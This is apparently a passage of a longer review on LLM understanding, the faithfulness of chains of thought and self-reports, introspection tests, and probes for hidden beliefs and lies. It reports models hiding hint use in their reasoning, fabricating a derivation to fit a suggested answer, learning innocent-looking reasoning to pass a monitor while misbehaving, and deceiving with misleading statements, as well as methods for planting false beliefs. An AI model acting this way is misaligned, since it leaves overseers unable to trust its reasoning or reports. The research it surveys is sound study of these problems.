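Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. For each concept it had defined correctly, a model then had to judge whether examples were genuine, produce its own examples, and edit an example so that it did or did not fit the concept.

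The models made mistakes in about 40% of the examples they produced and of those they edited. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best at producing examples, with 23% wrong, and Qwen2-VL did worst, with 62%. When the models judged examples by answering yes/no questions, they were wrong about 28% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Mancoridis and colleagues report this as a failure rate of 0.55 because they doubled the figure so that 1 would represent guessing.

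A model could make these mistakes because it has a consistent but slightly wrong idea of the concept, like the person who miscounts the syllables in haikus. To test this, Mancoridis and colleagues had models write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them in a separate prompt whether it was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, so its mistakes do not all come from one consistent idea. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, contradicted itself less than 2% of the time.

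In another test, each model wrote new questions related to ones it had already answered correctly, answered them, and then graded its own answers. About 31% of the grades differed from the expected ones. For example, a Claude model wrote that two people are third cousins if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers, then marked this correct answer wrong. Overall, the reasoning models did no better than the others on this test, although they had contradicted themselves much less on the first.

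The blog post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that students often memorise definitions without being able to use them, and that the experiment never measured how often people make the same mistakes. This is a strong objection, because the argument depends on a difference between models and people, and Ryle's chess player was human. Mancoridis and colleagues reply that no human who understood the concept would make some of the models' mistakes. The rhyme example is fairly convincing, but examples cannot show how common such mistakes are. The post's writer guesses that people would fail less often than the models did.

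Mancoridis and colleagues also considered the objection that giving a definition is too easy a test. They counted a model as having passed only if it also judged some examples correctly, then checked whether it could answer ten further questions about the same concept. The results improved only modestly. But ten questions are a demanding test, because someone who has a 90% chance of getting each one right, with independent errors, will get all ten right only about a third of the time.

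All seven models in the main experiment date from 2024 or early 2025, and no one seems to have published a repeat of it on newer models. The rates are therefore weak evidence about 2026 models, especially since o3-mini already almost never contradicted itself about its own examples.

The experiment shows that a correct definition on a model's stated list may be weak evidence that the model can apply it. If Ruth explains slant rhyme well, a friend will reasonably expect her to recognise one, but the same explanation from GPT-4o was a much less reliable guide. Polanyi's cyclist had the reverse problem, since she could keep her balance but could not state the rule. An observer could still write down which examples the model got right and wrong, so the expressible list includes its failures. But whether the list should also include "understands slant rhyme" is as unclear as whether Schwitzgebel's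 driver believed that the bridge was closed.

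## Whether stated reasoning and self-reports reveal why a model acts (2023 to 2026)

A list of someone's beliefs and actions can leave out which belief led to which action, as in the example of Inspector Clouseau and the butler. Chalmers's reason logging is still only a proposal, so people who want to know why a model gave an answer usually read its chain of thought or ask it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a model to classify 1,000 papers on chains of thought from 2024 and 2025. About 22% contained a method or a safety argument that would fail if the written reasoning did not match a model's computation, as did 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI.

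### Why Ruth took her umbrella

Suppose a colleague asks Ruth why she brought an umbrella, and she answers that the sky looked grey. Her answer may be false, if she never looked at the sky and brought the umbrella to return it to a friend. It may be true but incomplete, if the grey sky influenced her but she would have left the umbrella at home without a warning from her neighbour. Or it may be accurate only by coincidence, if she gives the same answer whenever anyone asks about her umbrella and the sky happened to be her reason that day.

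An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches the process that produced the answer. An experimenter can detect a false or incomplete explanation by changing something that might influence the answer and checking whether the explanation mentions it. Checking accuracy can't detect an explanation that is accurate only by coincidence. For that, the experimenter has to test whether the explanation changes when the real reason changes.

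### Hints in the question

Barez and colleagues recount an influential early test that Miles Turpin and colleagues ran in 2023. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions, preceded by worked examples in which the correct option was always in the same position. The models often chose the option in that position even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. In their explanations, the models never mentioned the position and gave detailed reasons for whichever answer they had reached.

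In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers ran a similar test on newer models trained to reason at length. They planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions, which Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, later adapted:

- a respected person's opinion that a certain answer is right
- a claim that the model chose that answer in an earlier conversation
- a visual pattern that points to the answer
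- something that looks like an answer key in the data attached to the question
- details of how an automatic grader will mark the question
- a statement that the answer came from unauthorised access to the key.

Experimenters test whether a hint had an effect by asking the same question with and without it. If a model answers A without the hint and C with a hint that points to C, the hint counts as used. Another model then judges whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it used only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

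A model that wavers between answers could also switch to the hinted one by chance. With four options, about a third of random switches would land on it. Most of the hints in Young's experiment changed answers far too often for chance to matter much. But when he reordered the options instead of adding text, he found only 186 switches in almost 6,000 attempts, and some of those may have been random.

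Young tested 12 models whose weights are publicly available. They acknowledged hints at rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not reliably do so more often. DeepSeek-R1 reached 75%, almost twice its earlier figure, but Young's hints were more explicit than Anthropic's, his judge applied a broader standard, and DeepSeek may have updated the model in the meantime. Barez and colleagues cite another study in which DeepSeek-R1 reached 59%.

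The measured rate of acknowledgement also depends heavily on the judge. When the hint was a professor's opinion, a procedure that began by searching for phrases such as "the professor believes" found that models acknowledged the hint in 97% of cases. The figure was 54% with a judge that checked whether the reasoning depended on the opinion. No single percentage therefore measures how candid reasoning models are, though every version of the test found many omissions.

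A keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87% of the reasoning texts but only 29% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it. This may be too strong, because the prompt told them to select exactly one answer, and a short reply would leave out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, a list of what a model states depends on whether it includes statements from the chain of thought.

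### What an omission shows

Some explanations in these experiments are false. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a model given a trigonometry problem with a suggested answer of 4. The model wrote a derivation in which a cosine came to 0.8, which led to 4. Its activations indicated that it had worked backwards, dividing the suggested 4 by 5 to get 0.8. The derivation therefore presents 0.8 as the reason for the answer, although the model had chosen that value to fit the suggestion.

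Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that many supposedly unfaithful chains of thought are only incomplete. A model computes in many places at once, so any short account of its reasoning in words must omit a lot. When they replaced chains of thought that didn't mention a hint with three dots, the model's answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many of their settings, and in 60% in one. In those cases, the text must have contributed to the answer. They also found that a hint could influence the answer through reasoning that never mentioned it. For example, a professor's opinion might lead a model to write down only the considerations in favour of option B, which might then lead it to choose B.

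Another test used many chains of thought sampled for the same question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 samples from Google's Gemma 3 4B mentioned it was close to 90%. A model that mentions the hint only 13% of the time has about an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts (1 − 0.87¹⁶), so someone who reads a single explanation will usually find no mention of the professor. For two other models, the chance of at least one mention in 16 samples stayed below 50%. Taking more samples hardly helped when the hint was hidden in data tags or visual marks.

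Zaman and Srivastava are right that omitting a cause is different from stating a false one, but an incomplete reason can mislead just as badly. Ruth might recommend a builder to her neighbour because he is cheap and reliable, without mentioning that he is her brother. Both reasons may be true and may have influenced her, but the neighbour would still want to know that the builder is her brother.

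It is also hard to show that a written step had no effect on a model's answer. Barez and colleagues describe a test in which researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's explanation of why the square root of 144 is 12. The model still answered 12. It may never have used the step, or it may have used the step the first time and recalled the answer the second time.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

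*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* also contains the best-known example of a model misdescribing its own method. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly adds 36 and 59. When a user asks how, it describes the method schools teach: 6 plus 9 is 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, and add 1, 3 and 5 to get 9.

Anthropic's researchers traced which activations contributed to the model's answer to 36 + 59 and found parallel routes. One estimates the size of the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60. Another finds the last digit, using what amounts to a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. If the estimate places the sum between 88 and 97, only 95 ends in 5, so the model does not need to carry.

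Barez and colleagues class this case as a loss of detail rather than a falsehood. That seems too generous, because the model described a method that would have worked but that it did not use. The schoolbook account is right that 6 and 9 determine the last digit, but in that account the 9 in 95 comes from a carried 1, whereas the model got it from the estimate.

It is less clear whether this is an error about the model's own beliefs. Ruth judges depth partly by texture gradients and has no beliefs about them. The routine for estimating sums may likewise be something the model runs rather than something it believes. The elicitable list would then contain a false belief about how the model adds, and the true account would belong only on the expressible list, where Anthropic's researchers have put it.

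### When the writing does the work

A model can add two small numbers or copy an answer letter from a hint without writing anything down. But it passes each piece of text through a fixed number of layers, so it cannot complete a calculation with too many successive steps in one pass. It can get further by writing down an intermediate result and reading it back. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (August 2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, argued that written reasoning is informative when a model cannot do a task without it. Barez and colleagues accept that chains of thought may be more faithful on hard problems for this reason.

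This good argument suggests that tests with easy hints make chains of thought look less useful for catching dangerous behaviour than they are. Planning to break into a computer system takes much more reasoning than copying the letter C. But a model that has to write out a long calculation does not necessarily have to write down why it is doing it. The written steps may also differ from the computation that produced the answer, even when the answer is right. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other two sides, 5 and 12. It reaches the correct perimeter of 30, although using the 16 it had calculated would give 33.

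Training can further weaken the connection between a model's stated reasoning and its behavior. When Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded a model for reasoning that passed a monitor, the model learned to write innocent-looking reasoning and continued to misbehave. A chain of thought is therefore better evidence of why a model acts when nobody has trained the model to make it look good.

### Planted thoughts

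Besides producing a chain of thought before an answer, a model can answer direct questions about its internal states. Testing those answers requires some independent knowledge of the states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) obtained this knowledge by inserting the states into the model himself, a method called concept injection.

To plant the concept of bread, for example, he recorded a Claude model's activations as it was about to answer "Tell me about bread". He then subtracted its average activations for other words, which left a pattern characteristic of bread. In a new conversation, he told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported a thought before mentioning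 the concept, since it could otherwise have worked out the answer from its own words. The model also had to name the concept correctly and stay coherent.

At the best injection strength and layer, about two thirds of the way through the network, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. It never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection. Injecting the same patterns during unrelated yes/no questions did not make it more likely to say yes, so a general bias toward yes does not explain its reports. When it failed, it usually reported no injected thought. In one failure, where the injected concept was the ocean, it denied detecting any thought and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." At high strengths, it often talked about the concept instead of answering the question.

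Lindsey regards these abilities as real but highly unreliable. The experiment can confirm only that the model detected a concept and identified it correctly, so he warns that the model's other remarks, such as that a thought felt intense or intrusive, may be made up.

In a related experiment, he filled in the model's reply to an unrelated sentence with a random word, such as "bread", and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually said it was an accident. If he had injected the concept of bread before the reply, the model was more likely to say it had meant the word, and it made up a reason for thinking of bread. Its answer about its intention thus depended on its earlier activations, as a genuine self-report should.

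### What counts as looking inward

If Ruth learns she is angry by hearing herself shout, a colleague who hears her can learn it the same way. Introspection should give her a way of knowing her own state that the colleague lacks, which philosophers call privileged access. Researchers disagree about what privileged access requires of a model and whether it is enough for introspection.

Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan proposed in 2025 that a model introspects if it accurately reports an internal state and the right kind of causal link connects that state to the report. Siyuan Song and colleagues objected that this definition is too easy to satisfy. They require the model to report its internal states more reliably than an outsider could by any method that uses the same amount of computation or less. On their view, a model that infers a fact about itself from text it has written has no special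 access, because another model could read the same text.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, treat privileged access as necessary but not sufficient for introspection. They first show that an experiment can easily seem to demonstrate introspection without requiring privileged access. In earlier work, models learned to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activations as the models read sentences about right and wrong. These labels largely followed the meaning of the sentences, so a model could often predict them from the text alone. When Singh and colleagues derived labels unrelated to meaning, the models did little better than always guessing the more common label.

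Concept injection tests require privileged access, since the prompt contains no trace of the injected concept. Singh and colleagues object that the model may only be detecting that something is odd. They added trials that left the activations unchanged but included a statement in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had seemed able to detect injections, often reported these trials as injections too. Even when given the option to answer "manipulation of the text", the models failed to distinguish these trials from injections.

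A report shows introspection in their strong sense only if the model also has a representation *about* its own state, such as "my normal state was altered". A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some number got too large could be accurate and have privileged access without having such a representation. Lindsey also lists this representation among his criteria and says he has only indirect evidence for it.

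The new trials do not refute his results. Singh and colleagues could not test Claude, and their models only had to identify the kind of trial, while Opus 4.1 also had to name the concept. A general sense that something is odd would not by itself produce the word "bread", but the injected pattern might cause that sense and separately make the word more likely, without the model representing a thought about bread.

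A model's accurate report that something is unusual is useful to someone listing its beliefs, whether or not the report amounts to self-awareness. A more important problem is that the model does not distinguish a concept inserted into its activations from a strange prompt, so the entry "someone has altered my activations" would often be wrong.

### Learning to report a preference

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, address the problem of reports that are accurate by coincidence. They trained Qwen3 32B to make choices for 100 fictitious characters, such as Gregor Samsa choosing a washing machine. Each character had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each of five attributes. To score an option, they first rescaled each attribute to run from 0 to 1, then multiplied it by its weight and added up the results:

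U(x) = Σ pᵢ · (xᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the option's value on attribute i, and pᵢ is the character's weight for that attribute. Suppose Samsa's weights are −100 for noise and −40 for price, and two machines differ only in noise and price. A quiet, expensive machine with values of 0.25 for noise and 0.6 for price scores −25 − 24 = −49. A loud, cheap one with values of 0.75 and 0.1 scores −75 − 4 = −79, so Samsa should choose the quiet one.

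The training data contained the correct choices but not the weights. The researchers used the model's choices to estimate the weights it was using, and asked it to state those weights in separate conversations. After 1,000 training steps, the estimated weights had a correlation of 0.82 with the characters' true weights, but the stated weights had a correlation of only 0.25 with the estimated ones. After 3,000 steps, the correlation between stated and estimated weights had risen to 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything.

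The earlier version of the model is a clear counterexample to the view that a list of what a model can state captures its goals. Five numbers could express the preferences that guided its choices, but when asked for those numbers, it gave mostly wrong ones. Better questioning would probably not have helped much, because the problem seems to have been where the network stored the preferences. In the version that reported accurately, the same layers mattered most for choosing and for reporting. In the earlier version, the layer that mattered most for choosing came 11 layers later, which the researchers suspect was too late for the parts of the network that put things into words. Training only the early layers of a smaller model, which normally could not report its preferences, made its reports markedly more accurate.

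Atkinson and colleagues tested whether a model's accurate report of a preference comes from the preference itself. They trained 32 pairs of models on one new character each and estimated how much each newly trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting. They then measured how similar the two patterns of contributions were, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The similarity averaged 0.34 for models that reported accurately and 0.08 for models that did not.

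The method does not require anyone to understand the report, so it might one day help to check claims that nobody can verify from behaviour. So far, it separates groups of models better than individual models, because individual scores overlap. Some models that reported accurately had low scores, and the researchers suggest that these may be "correct confabulators", whose reports are true but do not come from the process they describe. The preferences were also unusually simple, consisting of five weights, and it is not clear what the equivalent would be for a model's reason for recommending a medical treatment.

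### Asking how happy a model is

In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) found that a simple rating question changes the state it asks about, which an ideal question would not do. They studied eight models with 1 to 27 billion weights, over 100 conversations each. At every turn, they asked the model to rate a state, such as how happy it was, on a scale from 0 to 9. They compared these ratings with the output of probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a particular piece of information from a model's activations.

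Even in cases where a rating was clearly related to the probe's reading before the question, that reading explained only 2% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 13.6% for the reading just after the question. The question typically moved the reading about three standard deviations from where it would have been after the user's next ordinary message. Asking about the length of the last reply moved it just as far, so the shift was not specific to questions about feelings.

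When the researchers pushed the activations towards happiness, the happiness rating usually rose, so the ratings were not arbitrary. But a rating was most closely related to the probe for its own state in only 9 of 32 cases, and a model's rating of itself was almost as closely related to its rating of the user. Martorell and Bianchi admit that their probes may measure the emotion a text expresses rather than a state of the model. That would complicate any claim about happiness, but a rating that does not match the tone of the model's last reply is still a poor measure. The models were small, and larger ones might do better, although within the range tested the larger models' ratings were no more specific to the right state.

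### Four pairs of stockings

People also misreport their reasons. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected the classic evidence in 1977. In one experiment, shoppers examined a row of four identical pairs of nylon stockings and chose the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when an interviewer suggested it, nearly all denied that it had mattered.

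Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour with general ideas about why anyone would do such a thing. Shoppers know that people choose stockings for their knit or sheerness, so they give those as their reasons. An onlooker would have given much the same explanation. When such an explanation is right, it may be only because the general idea happens to fit.

This probably explains part of what models do. Their training text includes many people's accounts of how they add and why they chose an answer. A model that has learned from these can produce a plausible account without any information about its own activations, which would explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1.

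The comparison fits the hint experiments less well. The shoppers apparently did not notice the influence of position, whereas most hints were stated plainly in the prompt, and the model's reasoning text often mentioned them even when its answer did not. The shoppers were also explaining a choice they had already made. A chain of thought comes before the choice and can affect it, so it is more like thinking aloud. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people's reports are more trustworthy when they think aloud during a task than when they explain themselves afterwards.

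The comparison with people also does not justify relying on a model's explanation, since a hospital would check the records before accepting a doctor's account of a fatal mistake. Nisbett and Wilson allowed that people know a good deal about what they are thinking, feeling and planning, even when they are wrong about what caused it. Some philosophers add that Ruth can usually answer "Do you believe it will rain?" by considering the weather, without examining her mind. A model may answer questions about its beliefs in the same way. But considering the weather will not tell Ruth whether she took the umbrella because of the sky or because of her neighbour's warning.

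## Looking for beliefs a model does not state (2021 to 2026)

Researchers can read every number inside a language model, so when they distrust its answers, they can search its activations for signs that it takes a sentence to be true. They can't inspect Ruth's brain this way to find out why she took the umbrella.

### How a probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents "The hyena has a freshwater habitat" as true. She collects thousands of other sentences that she knows to be true or false and runs each one through the model. She records the activations at one layer for the last word, since only these can reflect the whole sentence. She then trains a probe to predict "true" or "false" from these activations alone.

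A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total t into a number between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Real layers have thousands of activations, but if a layer had only two, 1.5 and 0.5, with weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of zero, t would be 2.5 and the output about 0.92. Training adjusts the weights until true sentences score near 1 and false ones near 0. Together the weights define a direction, and activations further along it score higher.

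A probe has to be tested on new sentences, preferably about a new subject. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on subjects such as cities and chemical elements and tested them on one they had left out, such as animals. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated this with a larger model in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). Their probes classified 69% to 97% of the sentences correctly, depending on the subject and the layer.

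A high score shows that the activations contain information about which sentences are true, but not that the model uses this information. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the probe to an investor whose uncle is always wrong about whether a stock will rise or fall. The investor can forecast very well by reversing whatever the uncle says, but the uncle neither believes these forecasts nor trades on them. A complicated probe may also compute for itself whether a sentence is true, using activations that record little more than the words.

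### A board that nobody described

The best-known attempt to rule out both possibilities used the game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so a list of moves does not directly show which colour is on each square.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Its input was only sequences of square names, such as E6, drawn from a vocabulary of 60, with no description of the rules or the board. On new games, the move it ranked highest was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorising games does not explain this result, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed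 every game that began with it from the training data.

They then trained probes to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time, not much better than the same probes applied to an untrained network. Probes with an extra layer had an error rate as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% for the untrained network.

To find out whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues altered it. For example, if E6 held a white disc, they adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output for E6 changed to black. They repeated this at each later layer, because those layers would otherwise have used unaltered information. Changing one disc changes which moves are legal, and according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one.

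It also mentions the remaining worry that the more complicated probes might have computed the board themselves. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) largely resolved this. Linear probes worked well after all when they classified each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. Adding to the activations along the directions these probes found was also enough to control the network's moves. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on the game and reported further evidence that such models represent the board.

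The network can output only the names of squares, so it cannot state that E6 is black, whether or not it believes this. Questioning it therefore cannot add the entry to its elicitable list. Researchers can still add the entry to the expressible list, and they have better evidence for it than for most entries about what a dog believes.

### Searching for truth without an answer key

Anyone can work out an Othello board from the moves, but researchers hoped to read a model's knowledge in cases where nobody could check the answer. In 2021 Paul Christiano and colleagues named this problem "eliciting latent knowledge". They imagined a model that predicts what a security camera will show. If a thief tampers with the camera, the model might have information about the theft that the picture does not reveal. Training the model to answer questions that people can check might not help, because it could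 learn to give whatever answer a person looking at the picture would give.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to train a probe without telling it which answers were right. They paired each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", with the answer "Yes" and then with "No", and recorded the activations for both versions. The probe gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training makes this quantity as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

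(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second penalises uncertainty, so a probe that outputs 0.5 for both versions scores 0.25, while one that outputs 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.01. To stop the probe from merely detecting the word "Yes", the researchers first subtracted the average activations for all the "Yes" versions from the activations for each "Yes" version, and did the same for "No".

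Across five models and ten sets of questions, the probes were right 71.2% of the time on average, and the models' own answers 67.2% of the time. When a series of wrongly answered questions came first, one model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's did not fall. One would expect this if the model kept track of the truth and the wrong answers affected only what it stated. However, the method finds two groups without determining which is the true one. Burns and colleagues reported whichever labelling scored higher, so no probe could score below 50%.

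### "The earth doesn't orbit the sun"

Levinstein and Herrmann tested both kinds of probe on negated sentences. Probes trained on labeled affirmative sentences classified only 37% to 41% of negated scientific facts correctly, which is worse than guessing. Adding the affirmative versions of the same facts and 550 negated sentences about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to between 53% and 60%.

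The probes trained without labels scored between 50% and 57%. At two of the three layers reported, they had learned to detect negation, with average outputs of at least 0.97 for affirmative sentences and below 0.04 for negated ones. Detecting negation makes Burns and colleagues' formula almost zero whether or not the sentences are true.

Better training data might fix that failure. Levinstein and Herrmann also object more generally that many properties coincide with truth on any usable set of test sentences. A researcher can label only settled facts, and nearly all of these are also commonly believed and easy to check online. A probe that detected "true and commonly believed" would therefore pass the test but fail on disputed questions, where people would most like to use it.

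Requiring consistency does not exclude these properties. Let x be a sentence and P the claim that x is commonly believed. Then

Pr(x and P) + Pr(not x, or not P) = 1

because exactly one of the two alternatives must hold. The same is true of any other property, so probabilities that add up to 1 do not identify truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) raises a related problem: once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is gone, the next most prominent difference between the two versions may not be the model's knowledge either.

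### Four standards for a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for when a representation counts as a belief, which would help if neither accuracy nor consistency is enough. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires the representation to be mostly right where the model should know the answer, since true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well. Coherence requires that a sentence and its negation get opposite verdicts, that rewording a sentence doesn't change its verdict, and that the method of reading the representation also works for combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French". Uniformity requires the same method to work for sentences about cities, numbers and job applicants.

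The use requirement is that the model relies on the representation, as a belief, when producing its output. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine telling a model that it is raining and asking whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. A researcher then shifts the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model now recommends the newspaper, this is evidence that it was using the representation. The test is harder than the one for Othello because what a model does with a belief depends on its other aims, and a model that aims to deceive also benefits from true beliefs.

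The use standard distinguishes a belief from information that is merely present. It is close to Stich's requirement that a person can combine a belief with others to reach a conclusion. The uniformity standard, as Herrmann and Levinstein admit, is partly for the researcher's convenience. If a model stored its beliefs about cities and numbers in unrelated ways, it would still have them, but a probe trained on one subject would miss the other. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found some evidence of this in 2023, when the direction separating true from false statements about cities differed between affirmative and negated statements.

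### YES, 1,703 times

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, September 2026) examines how much of what probes find is hidden from someone reading the model's answers. A small model, Qwen3-0.6B, was given sets of premises, each with a possible conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. It did in 600 trials and did not in 1,103. Some of the invalid conclusions only swapped two things, such as "the module built successfully and the application passed as tested" instead of "the application built successfully and the module passed as tested". The model answered YES on all 1,703 trials.

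Linear probes nevertheless separated the valid cases from the invalid ones. When tested only on forms of argument absent from its training data, a probe scored a randomly chosen valid case higher than a randomly chosen invalid one about 97% of the time.

The model's output probabilities also contained most of this information. Villuri and colleagues call the model's score for YES minus its score for NO the margin. On a balanced set of 1,200 trials, a valid case had a higher margin than an invalid one 89% of the time, compared with 96% for the probe's output. But the margin was always above zero, so the model always chose YES. When the researchers raised the threshold for YES, using a single number fitted on other forms of argument, 81% of the answers were correct. Four worked examples in the prompt had almost exactly the same effect.

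Villuri and colleagues distinguish three regimes in which a model's answers reveal nothing:

- In miscalibration, the margin ranks the cases well, but the cut-off between YES and NO is in the wrong place.
- In concealment, a probe can separate the cases but the margin cannot.
- In absence, neither can.

In cases of miscalibration, a verdict is missing from the list of what the model states, but it belongs on the list of what can be elicited because better questioning can bring it out, as the worked examples did. Only concealment requires looking inside the model, and a probe then shows an unstated belief only if the model also uses the information the probe reads. In cases of absence, there is no reason to add an entry, though a more complicated probe might still find something.

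Most of the gap in this experiment came from miscalibration. The probe's advantage over the margin shrank from about 8 percentage points in the smallest model to less than 1 in a model with 8 billion weights. The clearest sign of concealment came from puzzles about an ant that takes two or three steps on a grid. On these, theršmargin ranked 59% of pairs correctly and the probe ranked 70% correctly. With four to six steps, both were close to chance.

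There are two reasons to be careful with the higher figures. A probe still ranked 82% of pairs correctly when the researchers removed the premises, so it was partly detecting conclusions that sounded implausible. The researchers also did not alter the activations to check whether the model used what the probes detected. They also tried the more common kind of experiment, in which a model writes its own answer and a probe predicts whether it is right. Ten simple features of the visible text, such as its length, predicted this at least as well as the probes. Some earlier studies that reported hidden knowledge may therefore have detected only what a reader could see in the answer.

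### The impossible licence plate

In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B how many licence plates have two different letters followed by two different digits, if the two letters must also be the same. No plate can meet these conditions, but the model calculated an answer. One probe on its activations classified the problem as unsolvable, while another predicted that the model would treat it as solvable.

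They trained the first kind of probe to predict whether a problem had a solution and the second to predict whether the model would treat it as having one. The two probes picked out different directions in all seven models they tested, with similarities from 0.26 to 0.65, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. Telling a model that the problem was very likely unsolvable changed only the second probe's output in 27% to 55% of cases, and only the first probe's in 8% to 13%. This fits the idea that a model can register that a problem has no solution without saying so.

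Xiros and colleagues used the correct answer as a stand-in for what the model knows, so Levinstein and Herrmann's objection applies. The probe may have detected features that unsolvable problems tend to share, rather than the model's knowledge. Two probes with different labels would also usually find different directions. Pushing the activations along these directions made two Qwen models more likely to call a problem unsolvable, but it had no effect on the answers from Gemma and Llama. There is therefore little reason to say that Llama used what the first probe detected in the licence plate problem.

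If probes reveal what a model believes, they should also expose its lies. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested this on 13 models whose hidden beliefs he had verified from their chains of thought. Probes that did well on models prompted to lie did much worse on these. Another model that read the chains of thought detected lies best, partly because Cooney had chosen beliefs that were visible there. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight probes on models playing characters such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the probes could not reliably separate the character's true answers from its false ones. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) adds that some models can deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. Researchers at Anthropic found it hard to do much better than asking a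 model whether its own statements were truthful.

### Moving the Eiffel Tower

Researchers can also test whether a model has separate beliefs by trying to change one. In 2022 Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They found that certain middle layers mattered most for recalling such facts. They treated a block of weights there as a lookup table that takes in a pattern for the tower and returns a pattern for what the model associates with it. They calculated which output pattern would make "Rome" the likely answer, then altered the weights so that the table returned that pattern for the tower and its other entries changed as little as possible.

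The edited model answered "Rome" even when the question was reworded. But someone who really believed the tower was in Rome would also change her mind about which river is nearby and whether she could visit the tower on a day trip from Paris. In 2023, Roi Cohen and colleagues tested such consequences and found that edits often failed to carry over to related facts. Dennett's neurologist had the same trouble trying to give Tom the belief that he has a brother in Cleveland.

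In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used 24 false claims to compare a newer editing method with direct edits to the weights and with persuasive prompting. One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F, which is a hundred degrees too hot. They tested this claim by asking the model to write code for a smart oven, or to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last. Direct edits mostly failed these tests. Prompting did well, but the model often gave up the claim when challenged.

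The third method was to train the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, written as if the claim were true. This worked much better. The model usually used the claim in related tasks and defended it against another model over several turns. It also kept to the claim when told that its training had included something false. The method worked less well for absurd claims. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could point out the error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Neither "believes" nor "does not believe" describes this model well, and the same is true of Schwitzgebel's driver.

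Probes trained on ordinary facts mostly classified the planted claims as true. Probes trained to find the planted falsehoods could still pick out most of them, though not the most plausible ones. Slocum and colleagues point out that this does not necessarily mean the model disbelieved them. The invented documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the probes may have detected the traces those words left in the model.

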